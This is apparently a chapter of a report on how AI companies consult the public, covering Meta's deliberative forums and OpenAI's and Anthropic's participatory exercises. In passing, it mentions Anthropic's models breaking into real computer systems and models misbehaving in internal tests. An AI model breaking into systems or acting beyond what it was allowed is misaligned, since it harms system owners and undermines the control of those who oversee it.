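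Longer trends are also hard to interpret. Practitioners Jack Stilgoe and Kathy Sykes wrote in *A little more conversation* that public engagement with science in Britain "has come a long way". But twenty years after the Lords report *Science and Society*, Robert Winston, a fertility doctor and member of the House of Lords, said that people still did not trust scientists, according to Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*.

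Polling contradicts Winston. The share of British people who told MORI and its successor that they trust scientists to tell the truth rose from 63 percent in 1997 to more than 80 percent by the late 2010s. But trust in civil servants also rose steeply, and nobody credits that to science festivals and citizens' panels, so dialogue may not explain the rise in trust in scientists. None of the organizers of these dialogues offered them to randomly chosen towns, which would have given firmer evidence of their effect.

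## What deliberative forums paid for by AI companies changed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying for deliberative forums in 2022. It has since held three about AI and joined five other companies in a fourth. Participants in Meta's own AI forums left with a better opinion of AI than they had before. It is much less clear whether they trusted Meta more afterward, or whether the forums mattered to anyone who did not attend.

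Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the first of the AI forums. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Clegg (2023) wrote that, with so much "hyperbole" surrounding AI, it was important for technology companies to be open about their work and "find new ways to bring people into the process".

### How a deliberative poll works

The forums use Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford University in the 1980s. Fishkin wanted to know what people would think if they had time and information, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think when a stranger asks them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes participants questioning experts who disagree with one another, in addition to the balanced reading, small-group discussion and repeated survey common to deliberative forums.

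*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants and a control group were chosen for Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. YouGov asked 16,344 adults from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States whether they would like to join a weekend of online discussions. Of the 5,476 who were interested, the organizers invited 3,974 and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would only answer the surveys. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which reuses data from Meta's forums, describes this division as random.

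Participants received written and video briefing materials, vetted by an outside advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. On October 28 and 29, 2023, they met by video in small groups. Software moderated the discussions by managing the speaking queue, prompting people who had not spoken, stepping in when someone was uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. Near the end, it helped each group write questions for experts. Each session lasted about three hours, according to Democracy Technologies, and a panel of six experts answered the questions the groups had voted for.

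All the attendees and the control group then took the second survey. Subtracting the control group's change from the attendees' change removes the effects of outside events and of answering the same questions twice.

Random assignment makes that comparison fair only if people stay in their assigned groups. Only 39 percent of those invited took part, while 74 percent of the control group finished both surveys. The organizers didn't send the second survey to invited people who stayed away, so nobody can compare everyone invited with the whole control group. The people who spent a weekend discussing chatbots were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

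Chang and colleagues call the samples highly representative and say the results apply to each country's whole population. YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender and education, but those weights can't correct for interest in AI. Before the 2023 forum, 59.5 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, whereas Pew found that only a third of American adults had used chatbots in 2024. The questions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain that gap.

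The Indian sample in a later forum was less representative of the population. Of its 261 participants, 62 percent were men, 45 percent had a degree and 18 percent lived in rural areas, where about two-thirds of Indians live. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which Fishkin directs and which runs the forums, nevertheless calls the sample representative of the country.

### Four forums and their effect on products

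| Forum | Participants | Main questions | Product changes Meta attributes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 (Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States) | What principles should guide chatbots' dealings with users? | Notices about AI activity, approach to memory, more neutral default |
| AI agents, October 2024 | 887 (India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey) | How proactive, personal and humanlike should agents be? | None named |
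| Industry-wide, November 2025 | 503 (India, United States) | Which tasks should people give to AI agents, and with what safeguards? | None named |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | 580 (India, United States) | When may AI glasses record, and who sets the rules? | None named |

The 2023 proposals covered whether chatbots should identify themselves as machines, remember past conversations, use emotional cues and serve as romantic partners. Over the weekend, participants learned about drawbacks as well as benefits. Agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose more than agreement with any other statement about AI on the survey, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. But the share who thought chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically fell, by 7.1 points in Brazil and 0.7 in the United States. By the second survey, 71.3 percent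 of the American participants had used a chatbot, nearly 12 points more than before, which is a gain in acceptance for the industry.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the results helped shape notices that tell users what its AI is doing and a decision to give its AI agents a more neutral style by default. It also reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use people's past conversations, as long as users know about it, and says this informed Meta's approach to memory.

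Memory is a doubtful example of public influence. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory in February 2024, so Meta would surely have built one anyway. Meta also acknowledges that participants wanted controls over personalization. Yet when it expanded its chatbot's memory in early 2025, it offered no way to opt out, as Alicia Shapiro reported in the trade newsletter AiNews. A spokesman explained that "the best experiences are personalized." Users could only delete individual memories. Meta adopted the personalization participants supported, which suited its business, but gave less weight to their condition that users be able to control it.

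An earlier forum, held in 2022 on bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual worlds, is a clearer case. It drew more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in its giving creators of public worlds a tool called mute assist, which automatically detects speech.

The 2024 forum moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, adapt to local culture and respond to emotional cues, especially if users are informed and in control. They also wanted people to learn about AI before using it, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Organizers had heard complaints that nobody could tell what the forums changed. In response, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in *Meta and Stanford’s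 Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would publish more about how it used the results, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants how they were used. Nearly a year after those results came out, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, listed the findings but no product changes.

Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for the industry-wide forum. Nonprofits including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials. Participants were comfortable with AI agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks, but wary of medical and financial ones unless they could protect their privacy and approve the final step. They preferred an agent that asked about their cultural norms to one that guessed.

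In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Fishkin said that by involving the public, "we're building trust". Neither that announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives figures for trust or for anything else the participants thought. Both say that discussions highlighted the need for transparency and education to build trust in agents. That finding is about what might raise trust in the technology, and it does not show that the forum raised it.

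Meta sells AI glasses, so the wearables forum dealt with a product already on the market. It asked whether glasses should constantly process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture. Among the 319 Americans, opposition to this rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent, and support for leaving control with the wearer rose from 72.5 to 85.5 percent. In India, support for always-on glasses fell from 52.5 to 39.4 percent. (The lab's text puts the second figure at 29.4, but only 39.4 makes the rows of its table add up to 100.)

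These shifts are the best evidence that the forums were more than advertising. After thinking harder about a feature that would collect a great deal of data for Meta, people liked it less. The small study groups in Britain's debate on GM food had reacted in much the same way. Meta has said little about the consequences. According to its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, its product teams "receive briefings" on the findings.

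### Gains within forums and losses between them

At each of Meta's AI forums the lab combined three questions into one measure, the share of participants who think AI has a positive impact on their everyday life, work and personal life:

| Forum | Country | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
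| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 (wearables) | India | 77.7% | 82.3% | +4.6 |
| 2025 (wearables) | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Positive views rose in all eleven samples, which can't be due to chance. But American participants in 2025 started out 11.6 points less positive than those in 2023. That gap was larger than the gain from either forum, so even after deliberating, the 2025 group was less positive than the 2023 group had been beforehand.

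The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American participants contains a mistake in its description of this drop. It says positive views fell by 9.7 points after deliberation, from 54.4 to 47.2 percent, but those figures differ by 7.2 points. The same sentence attributes the 47.2 percent to the industry-wide forum, although the table gives it for the wearables forum, so the 9.7 may be left over from a report on the other event.

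The samples included 393 Americans in 2023 and 319 in 2025. Between those years, the figure before deliberation fell 11.6 points. That exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which is about 7.3 points, or 10.3 with a design effect of 2. The figure after deliberation fell 7.2 points, which is just within its 7.4-point margin even without a design effect, so that fall could be due to chance.

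The fall in starting views seems more likely to reflect a difference in who volunteered than a change in the national mood. National surveys over the same two years showed concern about AI holding steady, and Gallup found fewer people saying that it does more harm than good. The 2023 forum took place when chatbots were a novelty and may have attracted enthusiasts. In India, by contrast, participants began 6.4 points higher in 2025 than in 2024 and ended at almost the same level.

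The gains don't accumulate, since each forum recruits new people. The 393 Americans who thought a little better of AI in 2023 had no visible effect on the starting views of the 319 who followed. Neither Chang and colleagues nor the lab's 2026 reports include a later survey of participants, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted beyond the weekend.

Some of the gain may come from Americans forming an opinion for the first time rather than changing their minds, since they often began with none. For example, the share who wanted governments to decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 31.6 to 38.9 percent, but the share with no opinion fell from 10.6 to 3.2 percent and the average rating barely changed. The rise in positive views of AI could partly have the same cause, which can't be ruled out because the lab publishes only the positive share.

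The control groups are of limited help in measuring what the forums changed. Chang and colleagues compared the changes among participants in 2023 with those in the control group. In 2026 the lab compared the two American groups only before the event, which shows that they started out alike but not how much of the nine-point gain would have happened without the event.

Attending a forum also means using AI. Participants in 2025 could question a chatbot about the briefing materials, and 56.5 percent of the Americans and 85.2 percent of the Indians did so. An automated moderator then ran their discussions. Finding both tools useful might raise a person's opinion of AI, whatever the briefing materials contained. Most participants liked the experience. Among the Americans, 87 percent rated the event valuable, although 20 percent agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's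 opinions.

In the advertising trade publication MediaPost, *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested, based on the 2023 results, that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about AI through advertising and public-service announcements. This is the deficit model again, and the forums offer it little support. Among American participants in 2025, the share who could define an AI "hallucination" (a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact) rose from 38.4 to 55.0 percent, but the share who knew what kind of data chatbots learn from hardly changed, from 12.0 to 13.4 percent. An advertisement also leaves out most of what participants got, including opposing experts and the chance to argue with strangers.

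### Whether participants trusted Meta more

A better opinion of AI is not the same as trust in Meta, which sponsored the 2023 forum, and none of the key takeaways Chang and colleagues list from the forum concerns trust in the company. *Rebuilding Trust?*, a paper by Kim, Dale and Tsoir for the 2025 conference of the World Association for Public Opinion Research, uses data from the same forum to examine trust in Meta and in other people.

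The method is called difference-in-differences. If trust in Meta had risen from 30 to 36 percent among participants and from 30 to 32 percent in the control group, the estimated effect of the forum would be 6 − 2 = 4 points. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum, which is doubtful when most of the people invited stayed away.

The abstract for their paper gives no result, only the observation that earlier studies of whether such events build trust in their sponsors have had mixed findings. A small effect would have been hard to detect. With 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls, and a typical correlation of 0.5 between a person's first and second answers, the study would have an 80 percent chance of finding an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations:

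- All four countries: 2.8 × √(1/1,545 + 1/1,108) = 0.11
- United States alone (393 participants, 238 controls): 2.8 × √(1/393 + 1/238) = 0.23

Weighting would raise both figures. The American data could therefore miss an effect as large as the loss of trust (0.21) that van der Bles and colleagues found when officials admitted uncertainty in words.

The nearest published measure comes from the wearables forum, which asked whether companies should decide how people use AI glasses. The table gives the share who agreed:

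| Setting | United States before | United States after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public places | 22.7% | 23.9% | 57.6% | 53.3% |
| Work or school | 23.0% | 34.1% | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Private places | 15.2% | 15.2% | 46.3% | 42.4% |

Only the American rise for work and school is statistically significant, based on average ratings, and some of those participants may have been thinking of employers rather than the makers of the glasses. Americans also became a little more willing to let companies set the rules in a future where many people wear such glasses (15.0 to 20.4 percent). Otherwise, people were about as reluctant to give companies this authority after two days of discussion as before. As with Anthropic's question about who should decide how AI develops, someone could trust a company and still not want it to have this authority. Still, if the forum had greatly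 improved people's opinion of AI companies, some sign of it should have appeared here.

### People who did not attend

Meta's four AI forums involved about 3,500 people in thirteen samples, a tiny fraction of the public in any participating country. Forums can raise public trust only if people who didn't attend hear about them and think better of the company as a result. The control groups can't be used to test this, because the organizers surveyed them twice and compared them with participants only to measure the effect of attending.

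Research on forums run for governments gives some idea of how people outside a forum respond to it. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, by Már and Gastil, reports survey experiments in three American states in which respondents were on average uncertain about small citizens' forums or inclined to distrust them. People of color trusted the forums more than white people did, and poor people trusted them more than rich people did.

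Forums seem to spread knowledge more easily than trust. In a Finnish field experiment, Leino, Jäske and Setälä (2026) found that people who read a citizens' jury's statement on forest policy learned something about the subject (*Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue*). A company therefore has a good reason to publish a forum's findings, since they could inform other customers, but the experiment is little evidence of whether those readers would trust the sponsor.

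*The Trust Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis* argues that even a well-designed forum cannot build trust when people lack confidence in the institution behind it. Members of the European Union's citizens' panels in 2021 and 2022 valued the discussions but doubted that the EU would respond sincerely. Meta may face stronger doubts, since Americans trust social media companies even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. But a company can change a product in weeks, while an EU panel's proposals must pass through many governments. Meta could win over some skeptics by showing them a change that required it to give something up.

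The automated moderator could also put people off, including those most suspicious of AI, whose trust a company most needs to gain. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment that described parts of a deliberation to members of an Ipsos panel, attributing each at random to a human or an AI facilitator. Respondents thought less of the process when told that AI helped run it, an effect called the "AI penalty". Participants in Meta's forums mostly liked the platform once they had used it, but people who only hear about a forum don't have that experience.

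An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly divide a national sample into three groups. They would tell the first that Meta had held a forum, tell the second what the participants wanted and what Meta then did, and tell the third nothing. They would then ask everyone how much they trust Meta. The second group should hear about a request that Meta refused as well as one it granted, because otherwise the experiment would only measure the effect of good publicity.

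### Who chose the questions

Meta sponsored the forums, and for the first one on AI it chose four countries with many Meta users. It also chooses the topics, which by its own criteria must be significant, involve hard trade-offs and have more than one possible solution. Stanford's lab designs the event and publishes the results, including ones that Meta may not have liked, and outside advisers vet the materials. These safeguards do more to prevent bias in the discussion than in the choice of topic.

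The 2023 forum's proposals were about how chatbots should behave, so participants could choose between a more and a less humanlike one. The questions did not cover who should pay when a chatbot causes harm, or whether outsiders should test a model before its release. Those issues are closer to what Americans say they want from AI policy. The wearables forum was broader, because participants could choose governments, workplaces or individuals over companies as rule-makers. But its premise was that AI glasses will spread.

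The method itself has no such limits. In October 2025 the same lab, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, held a deliberative poll on AI regulation, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab put proposals from a Colorado law on automated decisions to 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. An AI company could also pay for a forum like this, though it would risk participants calling for stricter rules on the company.

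Some evaluations of the forums come from people with a stake in them. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consulting firm that helped design and run the 2023 forum, concluded from its partnership with Meta that such events are feasible and produce concrete recommendations. Meta also supports a group of outside researchers who study the data. Independent academics can reach conclusions a company dislikes even when it supports them, and access to the data is valuable. But the company decides, or at least can influence, which questions the surveys include, and that limits what researchers can study.

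Meta left important questions about its chatbots out of the forums. Participants in 2023 had discussed whether adults should be able to use chatbots for romance. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages. Three weeks later, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, responded in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025). She called the reporting a reminder that a small group writes the rules for AI "behind closed doors". She defended the forums, including Meta's, but added that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asked policymakers to create institutions that would encourage companies to deliberate with the public.

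Siu's criticism is notable because her lab depends on companies volunteering. It also points to the main difference between these forums and Sweden's negotiations over nuclear waste, in which a town could refuse. Nobody at a Meta forum could veto a product, and outsiders could not see which decisions the company had kept off the agenda.

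## AI companies' own consultations and campaigns

Meta mostly asked its forums about products, while OpenAI and Anthropic have more often asked the public about rules, such as what a chatbot should refuse to write and how it should handle politics. Between 2023 and 2026 the two companies also paid outside teams to experiment with democratic methods, had an AI model interview tens of thousands of people, met with clergy and philosophers, and ran a television advertisement built around the public's worries.

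### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow within the limits of the law. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by October 20 and release its code.

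OpenAI supplied a list of questions, though teams could write their own. These included when AI assistants may give medical, financial or legal advice, and whether an image generator should show a varied range of people when a user requests "a CEO". The grants covered only how models behave, because OpenAI could then build a version that followed the participants' recommendations and compare it with the original. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also have a say on AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits, which are closer to what Americans tell pollsters they fear.

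The participants made no decisions, and OpenAI said from the start that the results were not binding, at least for now. It also said that it cared more about finding better methods of asking than about the answers.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reports on the work of ten teams, which a committee of employees and outside experts chose from nearly 1,000 applicants. Many found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behave. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with little internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, found that speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper struggled with Tagalog and other local languages.

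One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that each had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all, and majority voting left them with rules they strongly rejected. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, which is a gain in trust in fellow citizens rather than in OpenAI.

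OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team to collect public input and build it into the company's models. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI’s moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* raised a fair question, which nobody could answer until the team had done some work.

OpenAI had already joined one exercise that gave participants more control over the subject. According to a speech published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government unit for digital participation, about 1,000 Americans answered a survey for an assembly held with the company in June 2023, and their answers set the agenda for an online forum.

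### Public input on the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credited some changes in the February edition to pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

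Participants did not read the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

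If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its researchers did in a later study, 80 percent means that a person and the AI agreed on nearly five of the six pairs that four responses make. A person who ranked at random would match the AI on three, on average. The 80 percent figure may overstate how much people like the Spec. OpenAI concedes that its AI ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have favored popular answers even where the Spec gives little guidance. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and different ones would have given a different figure.

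Where people and the ranker disagreed, researchers and a second AI process each proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided on these proposals, weighing the participants' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits.

According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the announcement, one change OpenAI adopted clarified that the Spec lets models write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. OpenAI turned down proposals to allow erotica for consenting adults and political content tailored to particular groups, though many participants wanted each. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

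The refusals are easy to defend because each participant judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored political message that looks harmless once could be dangerous if a model writes a million of them. OpenAI also told the public what it had refused and why, which organizers of earlier dialogues often failed to do. However, the change it adopted mostly clarified existing policy, and it refused changes where the public wanted something new. OpenAI never showed participants the final wording, so it cannot be sure it understood them.

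In January 2026 OpenAI released the participants' own criteria for a good answer, about 15,000 across 986 prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these criteria predicted preferences by asking 982 people to rank new responses. When one response scored higher than another on the criteria, a given person preferred it a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The criteria matched the group's average ranking on about 75 percent of pairs, so a response that suits the group on average can still disappoint many individuals.

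The researchers also made a shorter list, with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to stay on economics without moral commentary, while others wanted it to point out drawbacks for women. The short list kept the mention of gender equality and dropped the request to stay on economics. Hitzig and colleagues admit that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders check how the company interpreted public views, but it does not commit the company to anything.

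OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes to the Spec have come from public feedback. It also says that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change and that a group of employees from several departments makes the final decision.

### A constitution drafted by the public

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, an AI grader picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle, and the model learns from those choices. As of 2023, Anthropic's employees had written all the principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) start from what they call a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones deciding how such models behave.

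Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that had begun organizing "Alignment Assemblies" earlier that year. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited about 1,000 Americans, aiming for a representative mix of age, gender, income and region. It accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read about it in the news. In a trial without this screening, confused participants had submitted irrelevant statements. The screening made the exercise workable, but it excluded people who had not been following AI.

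Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic supplied 21 example statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, or that concerned what the product could do rather than what values it should have. One rejected statement was that AI should be kept away from people with criminal records.

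Only 275 statements were left. Even if all 38,252 votes went to those statements, each received an average of about 139, from roughly one participant in eight. With that many votes, the margin of error is about 8 points, so it was often unclear whether participants agreed with each other about a statement.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, and Anthropic kept only statements that both groups supported. This excluded the deepest disagreement Anthropic mentions, over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as principles a grader could apply.

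About half the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, especially disability.

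Those were research models, but in March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. One principle is a small change to a list that had 58 in 2023, and adding it required little of the company. Still, participants can trace it to what they wrote, which most people at Meta's forums cannot do. Anthropic also published the data, the code and a list of its own doubtful decisions, including its failure to adapt the training prompts to the public's principles.

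### Interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic's largest exercise by far used Claude as the interviewer. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of the model about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages.

According to Anthropic, researchers using its interviewing tool define a study's goals, and Claude then drafts an interview guide. In this study, Anthropic set the main questions, which were the same for everyone and included what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. Claude chose the follow-ups, sorted the answers into categories and helped pick out quotations.

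Claude's follow-up questions drew out motives that a multiple-choice survey would have missed. Many people first talked about productivity but, when asked why it mattered to them, said they wanted more time with their families. A Colombian office worker said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Eighty-one percent of respondents said AI had already brought them a step closer to what they wanted.

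The sample is a poor guide to public opinion, because people who distrust AI are unlikely to have a Claude account and even less likely to accept an interview with Claude. A large sample does not remove this bias. Britain's debate on GM food drew thousands of forms, which exaggerated hostility to the crops, and here the bias surely runs the other way. The users' most common worry was unreliability (27 percent), ahead of jobs and the economy (22 percent), while the broader American public put job loss first when Anthropic surveyed it through YouGov. The two studies asked their questions differently, but it makes sense that regular users think first about the mistakes they see.

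Anthropic could learn from the interviews what its customers value. The interviews were less suited to giving anyone a say, because the company asked participants about their hopes and fears but not about any particular decision.

### Dialogues with religious and other groups

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had been meeting scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) does not name the groups. Anthropic chose the subject, the "moral formation" of AI, meaning how a model acquires a good character and keeps it under pressure.

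In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. This led to an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and in several of the company's internal tests, models with the tool misbehaved markedly less often. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call it, and has promised more results.

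This is a good example of dialogue improving a decision, one of Pidgeon's reasons for holding it. It has limits as a way to build public trust. The company invited experts in ethics but did not name them, so their communities cannot tell whether anyone spoke for them. In 2025 Clark had urged the industry to listen to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. Anthropic began with religious leaders and said legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions would be next. It said later conversations would cover how AI is changing work and the distribution of power, but it did not list unions among the groups it would consult.

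### The "hard questions" campaign

On July 9, 2026, Anthropic asked the public to send in its hardest questions about AI. Its examples included "Who decides the rules for AI?" and whether AI makes the world more dangerous. Anthropic promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it took, and to be clear about where it might fall short.

A 90-second film accompanied the invitation. It aired "extensively during the World Cup", according to *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) by STALKR, an agency that worked on the film's imagery with the advertising agency Mother London. Worried and challenging voices speak over still photographs, some deliberately provocative. The campaign's website, Anthropic's *There’s hope in hard questions*, features people the company met while traveling around the United States. One is Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six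 years for a diagnosis of her chronic illness and asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker.

ContentGrip's *Anthropic’s new Claude film bets on “hard questions” as a brand stance* welcomed the film's approach as "something more human" than the usual split between hype and fear. But ContentGrip writes for the marketing trade and STALKR helped make the film, so their views don't show whether ordinary viewers believed it.

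A hostile viewer could easily object that the company in the film asks whether its own product is dangerous and then goes on selling it. Senator Moreno made much the same complaint about Amodei's warnings three months later. Another problem is that an advertisement can only claim that a company listens. In the Singapore experiment on imaginary AI companies, people gave better grades to firms that heeded feedback, but they were told as a fact that the firms had done so.

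Polls taken before and after the campaign cannot isolate its effect, because Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins to real computer systems three weeks after the film appeared, and that news could have offset any gain from the film. Advertisers usually solve this problem by showing a film in some regions but not others and comparing opinion of the brand in both. This would be worth doing for Anthropic, because most American adults had no opinion of the company that spring, and the film was probably the first impression many of them had of it.

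The promise to report back matters more than the film because the public can check whether Anthropic keeps it. On launch day the website already had a link reading "See our progress so far", but that progress must have been on work already under way, since questions sent in through the campaign could not yet have led to anything. Two weeks later Anthropic updated its Transparency Hub, which describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. The hub is organized by those commitments, under headings such as risk assessment, rather than by the public's questions. After the break-ins, Anthropic also published a list of the previous month's changes to its security and alignment work. That list is close to the kind of report it had promised, although an incident prompted it.

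A parent who asked whether AI can give their children a better future needs a different kind of answer, such as a page that lists the question alongside what Anthropic did about it and what it decided not to do. "Who decides the rules for AI?" will be the hardest question to answer this way, because few Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies to make such decisions. Acting on that result would mean letting someone else make some of those decisions.

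### Why companies struggle to involve the public

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. For its study *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to large companies, and three were outside experts on public participation.

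The practitioners thought involving the public was good, and some felt obliged to do it. But the method they mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, usually experts in a field rather than members of the public. Most could not describe much participatory work at their own companies, even though the researchers had recruited people with a known interest in the subject.

They described several obstacles:

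- **Cost.** Participation takes time and money before it yields anything, and most AI staff have no training in working with communities. One interviewee ranked it below making language models more truthful.
- **Isolation.** Nobody clearly had responsibility for it. Individual enthusiasts took it on, companies did not reward them, and burned-out staff had no time to learn from one another.
- **Fear of exploitation.** Interviewees worried about using people from marginalized groups to make a product look responsible.
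- **Secrecy.** Companies saw their methods as commercially valuable and publicity as a risk, so they had little reason to share what they learned.
- **Lack of context.** It is easier to ask people about a specific product than about a general-purpose model with countless uses. One exercise on AI models in general lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result.

Commercial pressure could also directly affect the findings. One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The interviewee doubted that outside criticism made much difference, since five years of bad headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

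Twelve interviews, mostly with people from the researchers' own networks or their contacts, cannot show how common any of this is. The study also came before every exercise described above, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published methods and data that the interviewees would have expected a company to keep private. Groves and colleagues' central finding, that participation in commercial labs gave participants no decision-making power, has held up better.

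### Participation-washing and the companies' reply

The exercises differ a good deal in who took part and what came of them:

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the questions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | At least 500 people required per team | OpenAI, or the team | Lessons on method, new team at OpenAI |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans familiar with AI | Participants, after examples and moderation | Two research models, one principle in Claude 3 |
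| Model Spec input, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Some changes adopted, others refused with reasons |
| Claude interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Anthropic | Findings on hopes and worries |
| Religious and cultural dialogues, 2026 | Invited thinkers from more than 15 groups | Anthropic | Experiment with a reminder tool |
| "Hard questions", 2026 | Anyone | Anyone | Promise to report actions |

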